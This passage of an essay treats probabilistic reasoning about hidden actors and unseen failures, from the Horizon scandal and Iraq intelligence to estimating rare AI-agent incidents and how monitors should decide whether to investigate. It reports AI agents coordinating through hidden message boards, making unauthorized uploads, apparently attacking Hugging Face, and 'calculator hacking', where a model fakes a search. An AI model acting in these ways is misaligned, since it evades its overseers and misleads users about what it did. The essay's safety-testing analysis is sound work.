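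Jervis defends part of this reasoning. A government making one banned weapon is more likely to be making another, so several doubtful reports can reasonably support each other. He thinks careful analysts would still have judged that Iraq probably had active programs, but with much less certainty. The true explanation for Iraq's behavior was harder to believe. Saddam wanted Iran to think he had banned weapons, and his scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger.

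This defense is weaker for the last months before the war, when UN inspectors returned to Iraq and found no trace of the weapons. The agencies did not reassess their conclusions. Jervis suspects that people stopped examining the evidence carefully once they saw that war was coming anyway. He also doubts that better intelligence would have prevented the invasion, so we can't blame the estimate for all the harm the war did.

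The same agencies correctly refused to conclude that Saddam was collaborating with al-Qaeda, despite pressure from the Bush administration and scattered reports of a connection. CIA analysts thought an alliance did not fit how Saddam saw his interests. Their low prior kept them from linking two real enemies who were not working together.

### Hundreds of thieves or one faulty system

The British Post Office suspected too many hidden actors and missed a real one. In 2000 it introduced an accounting system called Horizon across its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

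In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could cause apparent shortfalls. The Law Gazette reports that 550 former subpostmasters had joined the case, and that Fraser likened the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". Computer Weekly quotes his criticism of the Post Office's "refusal to consider any possible alternatives" to its view of the system.

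A hidden actor can be a software fault, and faults in the Post Office's Horizon software caused shortfalls in many branches. The Post Office ruled out such faults, so it had to find a culprit in each branch. Suppose that in one year, theft causes a shortfall in one of 1,000 branches and faulty software causes shortfalls in five others. Any given shortfall is then five times as likely to come from a fault as from theft, but anyone who rules out faults will blame theft for all six and be wrong about five.

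The convictions then made Horizon look more reliable. In 2021 the Court of Appeal said that the Post Office had treated shortfalls in an unreliable system as "incontrovertible loss" (quoted in a later judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2024). Defendants could not prove otherwise, because the Post Office did not disclose evidence that would have undermined its case. A conviction was therefore poor evidence that Horizon worked, because a court might well have convicted the same person even if Horizon was faulty.

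The Post Office has admitted that it may have used unreliable computer evidence to prosecute more than 900 subpostmasters, according to the New Law Journal. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that the official inquiry found at least 59 people contemplated suicide and more than 13 may have killed themselves. The Post Office could have looked for a common cause without first deciding that anyone was innocent, for example by checking whether shortfalls became more frequent as branches switched to the Horizon computer system.

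### People posing as machines

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, observers suspected the agents of things that people had probably done. Within days of the site's launch on January 28, 2026, accounts had posted manifestos against humanity and founded a religion about crustaceans, and they seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

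Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced six of these viral phenomena to the accounts that started them. Moltbook's agents normally woke at regular intervals of four hours or more and decided whether to post. A person could prompt an agent at any time, which would make its posts irregular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggested an agent acting by itself, and a result above 1 suggested human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5 and 55% scored above 1. None of the six phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts with signs of human involvement, the platform's design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

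After a security breach, Moltbook shut down for 44 hours, and people then had to reconnect their agents by hand. This provided a check on the method. If people were paying close attention to the irregular accounts, those accounts should have returned first. In the first six hours, 88% of the accounts that posted were irregular, a much larger share than usual.

But irregular timing does not prove that a person wrote a post. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random one time in ten would score 0.95 on Li's timing measure, almost in the human group. The shutdown could also make a regular agent look irregular unless the calculation excludes it. The measure also did not correlate with promotional language or with the characteristics of the accounts' owners. The results are good evidence that people influenced much of Moltbook, but weaker evidence about any particular post.

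Other evidence supports Li's conclusion. The site's security was so poor that anyone could post as any agent. Euronews (2026) reports that Peter Girnus, an American product manager, said he posed as an agent to post a viral manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans". He made this confession on social media and says he fooled people as a joke, so it needs checking too. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* adds that many of the most popular posts about the site on X were fake.

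Moltbook did have hidden actors. Li found that four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of one another, had produced 32% of all the comments. This was large-scale spam, which is a much less exciting discovery than a machine religion.

These false alarms did much less harm than a wrongful conviction, but they gave people a reason to discount later reports of agents organizing on message boards, which OpenAI's agents began doing that May. No public evidence shows that Moltbook influenced anyone who saw the early signs, though it would have been reasonable for someone to learn from it to suspect a hoax.

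### Why the signs look clear afterward

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them nothing about the result, and told each of the others that the British had won, that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in one of two kinds of stalemate. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been, given the description.

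People who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who had heard that the British won gave it about 57%. People who believed one of the other, false endings also gave that ending a higher probability. The ending people had heard also affected which facts in the description they thought mattered. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, but their knowledge still influenced them.

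Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, most overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had occurred.

Hindsight therefore makes missed warnings look clearer than they were. Jervis's example is the September 11 hijackers' flying lessons. If the attackers had used trucks full of chemicals instead, he writes, people would now be asking why nobody had noticed the Arabs enrolled in truck-driving schools. He is sure a search of the old reports would turn up some such students.

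A false accusation can have the same effect, since Fischhoff's participants found the false endings likely too. Once investigators believed that de Berk was a murderer, her diary seemed to fit. So the feeling that everything fits is poor evidence that a link is real. A better test is to give the original records, including the irrelevant ones, to people who do not know whom anyone suspects. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff later found that hindsight bias also shrinks when people explain how a different result could have happened.

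### Testing a suspicion

A theory about a hidden actor is self-sealing if its supporters can explain any possible evidence as support for it. This reasoning violates probability theory, because if one possible answer to a question would make the theory more likely, another must make it less likely. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance of a mole and is about to question a defector. If a "yes" would raise that chance to 50% and a "no" would raise it to 40%, the investigator should already have put it at 40% or more.

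An investigator who suspects a hidden actor should write down predictions before looking. Jervis suggests asking what Iraq would have needed if it had been rebuilding its nuclear program. Besides the aluminum tubes it was buying, it would have needed other centrifuge parts, and there was little sign that it was seeking them. CIA officers also rarely asked well-placed sources what they had not seen.

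Concealment only partly excuses a failed search. Suppose each search has a 40% chance of finding a weapons program if there is one. Ten independent searches that find nothing should then reduce the odds of a program by a factor of about 165. If Iraq hides things so well that each search has only a 10% chance, ten failures should still reduce the odds almost threefold. The failures are weaker evidence if the same trick caused all of them, but an investigator who explains them that way should look for evidence of the trick.

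Investigators who link incidents to one actor also need evidence that their suspicion could not have produced. OpenAI and Hugging Face found the same passwords and server name in separate inquiries, before either knew that the other was investigating the same agents. De Berk's presence at incidents was not independent evidence, because it helped determine which events counted as incidents. Doctors who did not know the nurses' schedules could have classified the events first to avoid this problem. In the Horizon cases, stolen money in a subpostmaster's bank account would have been evidence of theft that did not come from Horizon.

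Finally, the investigator should count the cases that do not fit. Even in the records that Elffers used, 13 of the 27 incidents happened when de Berk was off duty. Those 13 show how often patients died or needed resuscitation without her, though they do not clear her, since a murderer's colleagues also see patients die and Shipman's murders did not all follow the same pattern. An investigator who explains the 13 incidents by adding an accomplice or a second murderer should give the theory a lower prior, because it now requires two unlikely things to be true.

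## What prior should be given to behavior that has never been seen?

An investigator must choose a prior before lowering it, and behavior that has never occurred has no base rate. Suppose a company has run its AI agents 10,000 times without an incident, which here means an agent breaking into someone else's systems. Cromwell's rule excludes a prior of zero but doesn't determine what the prior should be. Several methods can estimate the chance of an incident in the next 10,000 runs, and the results range from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2, depending on the method and the company's assumptions.

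### Laplace's rule

In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before any trials, it treats every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* trials without an exception, the chance of an exception in the next trial is

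1 / (*n* + 2)

For the company, that is 1 in 10,002. The 2 added to the denominator is equivalent to two imaginary earlier runs, one with an incident and one without.

The figure covers only the next run, and the company will do many more. The chance that the next 10,000 runs are all clean is 10,001/10,002 × 10,002/10,003 and so on up to 20,000/20,001. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 10,001/20,001, so the company has about even odds of at least one incident. In general, the rule gives about even odds that a clean record will last for as many runs again.

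Laplace counted 1,826,213 sunrises in 5,000 years of history. But he added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons would be far more confident of another sunrise than the count alone justifies, according to *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026). His rule of succession is for people who know only the count.

People rarely know that little. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson applied the rule to when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Starting in 1956, when AI research began, the rule gives probabilities that nobody should have believed. It puts the chance of success at 50% in the first year and 91% in the first ten. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the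 ten-year figure rises to 99%.

Davidson's remedy is to choose a sensible probability that the event happens on the first trial. If that probability is 1 in *N*, then in the simplest version of his method, *n* trials without the event reduce it to 1 in (*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. If the company's engineers would have guessed 1 in 1,000,000 before the first run, 10,000 clean runs reduce this only to 1 in 1,010,000. The chance of an incident in the next 10,000 runs is then about 1%, which comes almost entirely from the engineers' guess. The record alone can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, because at those rates a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

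### Counting models instead of runs

Laplace's rule also assumes that the chance of an incident stays the same, but installing a new model may change it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating the chance of a failure would be "hopeless" if that chance could change arbitrarily from one run to the next, because past runs would contain no information about future ones.

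The company could count model generations instead of runs. Suppose its 10,000 runs came from four successive models, 2,500 from each. If none of the four had an incident, the chance that the fifth will have one is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Counting runs gives a 20% chance of an incident in the fifth model's first 2,500 runs, so the choice makes little difference here.

Testing the old models more lowers the estimate based on counting runs, but not the one based on counting generations. After a million clean runs of the same four models, counting runs gives the new model only a 0.25% chance of an incident in its first 2,500 runs. Counting generations still gives 17%, because the company has seen only four models. If the danger comes from an ability that older models lacked, the extra runs provide almost no evidence about the new model.

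But four trials are too few to correct a bad starting guess. Engineers who begin with a 1 in 50 chance per generation will still estimate 1 in 54 after four generations without the behavior. Davidson had the same difficulty with AGI. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. He found no definition of a trial that was clearly better than the others, so he gave some weight to all three. A company that gave equal weight to the 0.25% and the 17% would arrive at about 9%, because an equally weighted average is at least half of the higher figure, however small the lower one is.

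A change in conditions can also restart the count of runs without the behavior, even if the model is the same. OpenAI's agents could reach one another's notes in the package store, and the company had switched off many safeguards for its hacking tests. Runs under other conditions were weak evidence of what the agents would do under these.

### New kinds of failure

Agents that have never caused a serious incident have usually had plenty of minor failures. Good-Turing estimation uses these minor failures to estimate the chance that the next run will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Turing, who had developed it while working on Enigma. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) reports that Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but that Good later forgot the details.

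The estimate is the share of the sample made up of kinds that occurred exactly once. If 60 of the 10,000 runs in the company's log each produced a kind of failure that appears only once, the chance that the next run will produce a new kind is about 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. This is because, if one run were removed from the log at random, there would be a 60 in 10,000 chance that its kind of failure appeared nowhere else in the log, and the next run is in nearly the same position as the removed one.

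*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 10,000 observations, the estimate is within about five percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. That margin would be good enough for an estimate of 40%, but it is of little use to a company that hopes the answer is 0.6%. The error is often smaller, because the guarantee has to cover every possible pattern of failures.

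If the company logged no failures, the estimate would be zero, which is plainly too low. Software testers avoid this by counting kinds of behavior instead of kinds of failure. *STADS* (2018) sets out this approach, treating program testing like a search for new species in a forest. An error that no test has yet exposed would be a new kind of behavior, so the chance of such an error can't be higher than the chance of seeing something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the Good-Turing figure as an upper bound. If 200 of the company's runs involved behavior seen only once, harmless or not, the chance that the next run will cause an incident is at most about 2%.

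Li and colleagues adapted the idea for developers who check results as they test and stop when the risk looks low enough. They used 5,001 real sessions with AI coding agents. An AI judge had described the failures in these sessions, and a program had grouped them into 538 kinds. Drawing sessions at random from this fixed set let them compare their bound with the true chance of a new failure, which began at about 15% and slowly fell below 10%. The procedure took about 3,000 sessions on average to certify, with 95% confidence, that the chance was below 10%. Certifying a risk of one in a million this way would take far more runs than most companies could inspect.

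The result also depends on what counts as a new kind. If the company puts every unauthorized upload in one category, a note from one agent to another won't count as new. Li and colleagues add that their method doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, so it can't rule out a very rare but catastrophic one. They leave groups of interacting agents to future work.

### Near misses and steps

Some requests that get a harmless answer were more likely than others to get a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a harmful answer to each request instead of only recording whether one appeared. The most dangerous request in a thousand is usually worse than the most dangerous in a hundred, and they found that this increase follows a regular curve. They extended the curve from 900 requests to predict the most dangerous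 of 90,000. In tests of whether people could misuse a model to learn about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86% of these predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Testers have to name the harmful behavior first, and the method assumes that users will make the same sort of requests as the testers.

Another way to estimate the chance of something unseen is to break it into steps that people have seen. Suppose an agent must take three steps to cause an incident: write an unauthorized file to a shared store, find a route to the internet, and log in with a password nobody gave it. The company's log shows each step in 10 of 10,000 runs, but never all three in the same run. Multiplying the three rates of 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in a billion per run, or 1 in 100,000 for the next 10,000 runs.

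This multiplication is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose instead that one run in 250 gives the agent an impossible task. Those agents take each step one time in four, and other agents never take any of them. Each step still occurs in 1 run in 1,000, but all three occur together in 1 run in 16,000. The chance of an incident in the next 10,000 runs is 46%, and a company in this position would still have had a better than even chance of seeing no incidents so far.

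The log can help distinguish these two possibilities. For any given pair of steps, the company should expect two or three runs that contain both if impossible tasks are the cause, and none if the steps are independent. An engineer could check this in an afternoon, but only if the company kept records of all three steps and can match them run by run.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that the answer also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. They reanalyzed a published test in which an AI model failed all ten attempts at each of four steps in a task. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, these results certify with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task in 185 attempts is at most 1%. If the model keeps its progress, they certify the same limit for only 10 attempts.

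Agents that share a message board can build on one another's progress. In the company's case, suppose the three steps are independent but each agent can take up the work where an earlier one left off. Out of 10,000 agents, about 10 would succeed at any given step, and the group would have a 99.7% chance of completing all three in order. The company's clean record suggests that its agents do not yet work this way, but it does not reduce the risk if they start.

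An estimate built from steps also covers only the routes that somebody thought of. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that there is no other way to reach the goal, and they warn that the states testers prepare may differ from those an agent reaches on its own.

### When the argument may be wrong

Companies often rely on an argument instead of a record. Suppose the engineers calculate that the chance of an agent escaping its sandbox in the next 10,000 runs is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the chance of an escape if the argument is sound. The chance that the argument contains a serious mistake may be much larger than one in a billion. The full calculation is

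P(escape) = P(escape if sound) × P(sound) + P(escape if flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the chance of an escape would then be 1 in 100, the second part comes to 1 in 100,000. The first part, at one in a billion, is ten thousand times smaller, so the total risk would hardly change if the engineers lowered that figure to one in a trillion.

In their example, Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster if there is one, which multiply to about one in a million. The chance of disaster given a flaw is usually the hardest number to estimate. The company's record can limit it, since a flaw that gave every run a 1 in 100 chance of an escape would already have caused about a hundred escapes. The 1 in 100 must therefore be the chance of an escape across the next 10,000 runs combined, or after a change such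 as a new model.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Hospitals, where mistakes can kill, get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. A safety report for a particle collider put the risk of destroying the Earth in one particular way at less than 2 in a billion a year, but the argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one. The collider had been running for five years before the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the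 risk was even lower, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

The German navy made this mistake when it trusted Enigma. The specialists had counted the machine's settings correctly, but the count mattered only if an enemy had to try them all.

Doubts about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion should raise the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. For the same reason, doubts about an argument that disaster is nearly certain should lower it. A second argument can reduce the risk of a flaw, provided that it would not fail for the same reason as the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Two arguments from one team that shares a picture of what agents can do offer much less protection.

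### Explanations nobody has listed

Everything so far assumes that the company can describe an incident. In 1970, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony considered the harder case, in which the true explanation is one nobody has listed. A scientist who lists several theories should admit that this may have happened, so Shimony added a catch-all hypothesis that some unlisted explanation is true. Its probability is whatever the listed explanations leave over. He also advised giving any seriously proposed theory a high enough prior for evidence to have a real chance of supporting it.

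The company can get a rough prior for the catch-all from its own history. If 5 of its last 50 investigations ended with an explanation not on the original list, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (5 + 1)/(50 + 2), or about 12%, that the next one will too.

The catch-all's likelihood is much harder to estimate. Suppose the listed explanations together have a 95% prior, and each gives the new evidence only a 1 in 1,000 chance. If an unlisted explanation would produce such evidence 1 time in 20, the catch-all rises from 5% to 72%. If it would produce it only 1 time in 1,000, the catch-all stays at 5%. Nobody can calculate which figure is right, because "something else" makes no specific prediction. In his defective widgets example, Jaynes avoided this problem by naming the extra explanation, a broken machine, and specifying how many bad widgets it would make. The catch-all is therefore more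 useful as a reason to keep looking for explanations than as a hypothesis to test, especially when every listed explanation fits the evidence poorly.

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists should expect to have missed plausible alternatives to their theories. He studied 19th-century theories of heredity and found that leading biologists, including Darwin, repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fit their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. Reaching a conclusion by eliminating the alternatives is unreliable if the list is usually incomplete. Critics have replied that many more people now search for alternatives, and that a poor record on fundamental theories need not carry over to everyday questions. A company looking for the cause of a crash is better placed than Darwin because other people have investigated thousands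 of crashes, but it has no such record to draw on for a type of agent that is a few months old.

When someone thinks of a new explanation, the simplest rule takes its probability from the catch-all and leaves the probabilities of the listed explanations unchanged. A related proposal, called reverse Bayesianism, lets the old explanations lose probability but keeps the ratios between them fixed. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who study how people should reason as their awareness grows, give a counterexample. You see your partner go into your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests a possibility you had never considered, that they might be planning your surprise birthday party. This should make you think an affair is much less likely relative to an ordinary friendship.

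The same thing can happen in an investigation. Suppose a company finds strange files in its package store and suspects an outside hacker more than a software fault, because the files contain readable sentences. If an engineer suggests that the agents may be writing to one another, the sentences stop being evidence for a hacker. The hacker explanation should then lose much more probability than the software fault, even without new evidence. A monitor that recorded only its conclusion ("probably a hacker") can't make this correction.

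### After the first discovery

Under Laplace's rule, one incident roughly doubles the chance of another. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) works through the case of a single exception. For the company, one incident would raise the chance of an incident in the next run from 1 in 10,002 to 2 in 10,003.

The change is far greater for someone who thought the behavior might be impossible. Suppose the engineers initially thought there was a 50% chance that an incident was impossible, and otherwise followed Laplace. After 10,000 clean runs, they would be 99.99% sure that it was impossible and would put the chance of an incident on the next run at 1 in 100 million. A single incident would rule out impossibility and raise the chance of another on the next run to about 1 in 5,000, which is 20,000 times higher.

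One discovery can also raise the probability of similar behavior elsewhere. Suppose the company runs agents in 20 separate environments and estimates a 5% chance that training has taught them a general habit of setting up message boards. If they have the habit, each environment has a 50% chance of containing a message board. If they don't, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Before anyone looks, then, the chance for each environment is 2.6%. Once engineers find a message board in one environment, the chance for each of the others rises to 48%. The engineers should then search all of them, including those with different tasks and staff.

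Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point by analogy in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*. Someone who finds two cockroaches in a house should conclude that there are many more. If OpenAI's staff did find the agents on the German wiki by June 22, they had a strong reason to expect message boards elsewhere. Von Arx, who helped discover the wiki posts, doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the posts. That is hard to judge, since the staff who recognized the package store's message board on June 27 let the test continue.

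How far the lesson extends depends on what the cases have in common. A message board is good evidence about other agents with similar training, but very weak evidence about whether a model can design a virus. People also find more instances of a behavior once they start looking, even if it has not become more common. A company that sees reports double after a discovery should check whether the number of people searching has doubled too.

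### Forecasters' records

A company can adjust its estimates if it knows how similar forecasts have turned out. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four tests a year later. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. AI reached that score in July 2025.

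Davidson's central forecast, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, now looks far too low. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems already were, so anyone who used his figure as a complete forecast is partly at fault. Researchers who study misbehaving agents have also underestimated AI systems. Larsen was surprised by how early the misbehavior appeared, and Cotra by how well the agents cooperated.

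Forecasters have also overestimated AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still short of radiologists years later. Steinhardt's forecasters slightly overestimated progress on one of their four tests, which measured how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate tampering. They expected a score of about 70%, and the best system reached 67%.

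Recent forecasts of how AI would do on tests of ability have mostly been too low. Simon and Hinton were wrong about something else, which was when AI would take over whole jobs. An engineer who thinks an agent lacks the skill to break out of a sandbox should therefore distrust that belief more than a belief about how quickly customers will adopt a product. But the best-known errors are a biased sample. The tournaments are better evidence because their organizers chose the questions in advance.

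Forecasts of misbehavior have a shorter record. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an older model. Reviewers then count how often the new model misbehaves. The researchers used this method to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. Where the rate changed by at least half from the previous model, the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of 11 cases. For the rest, it was more accurate in only 3 of 9, so the previous model's rate was usually the better forecast when little had changed.

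The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulation and the real service.

Calculator hacking was also the only significant new kind of misbehavior that they knew of in ChatGPT across four releases. By Laplace's rule, one new kind in four releases implies a 1 in 3 chance that the next release will bring another. This estimate is crude, but much higher than most people would guess from reading millions of harmless conversations. Williams and colleagues caution that their method may fail when a new model gains abilities or tools, because old conversations give it no occasion to use them. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the most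 dangerous request were too low only 34% of the time, so they usually erred in the safer direction.

### When to investigate

A monitor does not have to believe in a hidden actor to look for one. An inquiry is worthwhile when

probability > cost of the inquiry ÷ loss it could avert

Suppose an incident would cost the company $50 million, and two engineers could search for signs of one for $20,000. If they were certain to find any problem in time to prevent the loss, the search would be worthwhile when the chance of an incident is above 1 in 2,500. If they had only an even chance of finding it in time, the threshold would rise to 1 in 1,250. An engineer who is 99.9% sure that nothing is wrong still has reason to approve the search, because the remaining 1 in 1,000 chance is above both thresholds.

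The table shows what the company should be willing to pay for an inquiry that would certainly prevent the loss.

| Method | Chance of an incident in the next 10,000 runs | Most the inquiry is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting runs | 50% | $25 million |
| Steps with a shared cause | 46% | $23 million |
| Starting guess of 1 in 1,000,000 per run | 1% | $500,000 |
| Flawed-argument correction | 1 in 100,000 | $500 |
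| Independent steps | 1 in 100,000 | $500 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 50,000, and the company may never learn which is right. It can still approve a $400 check, such as an automatic alert for every file an agent writes to the package store, because the check is worthwhile under every estimate. The disagreement matters for expensive measures, such as stopping all agents for a month. Before paying for one, the company should spend a little to find out which estimate is most plausible, for example by testing whether the three steps tend to occur in the same runs.

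Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that intelligence agencies often fail to consider probability and consequences separately before combining them. They criticize a textbook that tells analysts to rank explanations from most to least credible and concentrate on the top of the list, because a surprise attack or the collapse of a government usually starts near the bottom. They call the textbook's error consequence neglect. The opposite error, probability neglect, is to concentrate on how terrible something would be without considering how likely it is.

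### Does this justify chasing every fantasy?

A fantasy deserves attention only if there is some reason to think it is more likely than its opposite. Without this condition, if a one in a million chance can justify an inquiry, anyone with a frightening enough story may be able to demand one. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

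The probabilities of mutually exclusive fantasies also can't add up to more than the total chance of an incident. Suppose the company puts that total at 1%, and its staff invent 10,000 mutually exclusive stories about how an incident might happen. On average, each story has a chance of at most one in a million, so preventing it is worth no more than $50. Inventing more stories lowers that average without raising the total. The company would do better to buy checks that cover thousands of stories at once. An alert for unexpected files would work whether the agents were leaving notes, hiding stolen data or doing something nobody had described.

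The hardest version of the objection involves losses with no limit. In a dialogue by Bostrom, a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for the promise of an enormous reward later. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make the bargain look good. Some philosophers answer that the probability of a promise should fall as fast as its size grows. Others answer that there is a limit to how much any reward or loss can count. Neither answer has won general agreement. Few monitors face this problem, because the plausible losses from a stolen database or a fraudulent fund are limited. It is harder to avoid when the feared outcome is the end of humanity. In that case, the argument for action is stronger if it rests on a probability that people can defend with evidence.

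The harm an inquiry does to innocent people must be counted along with its cost. Comparing two server logs harms nobody, but arresting a nurse or accusing a subpostmaster of theft can ruin a life and so requires a far higher probability. The formula also counts only losses that the inquiry could prevent. If the people who believe in a hidden actor can't name any result that would change what the company does, the inquiry can't prevent any losses and isn't worth paying for.
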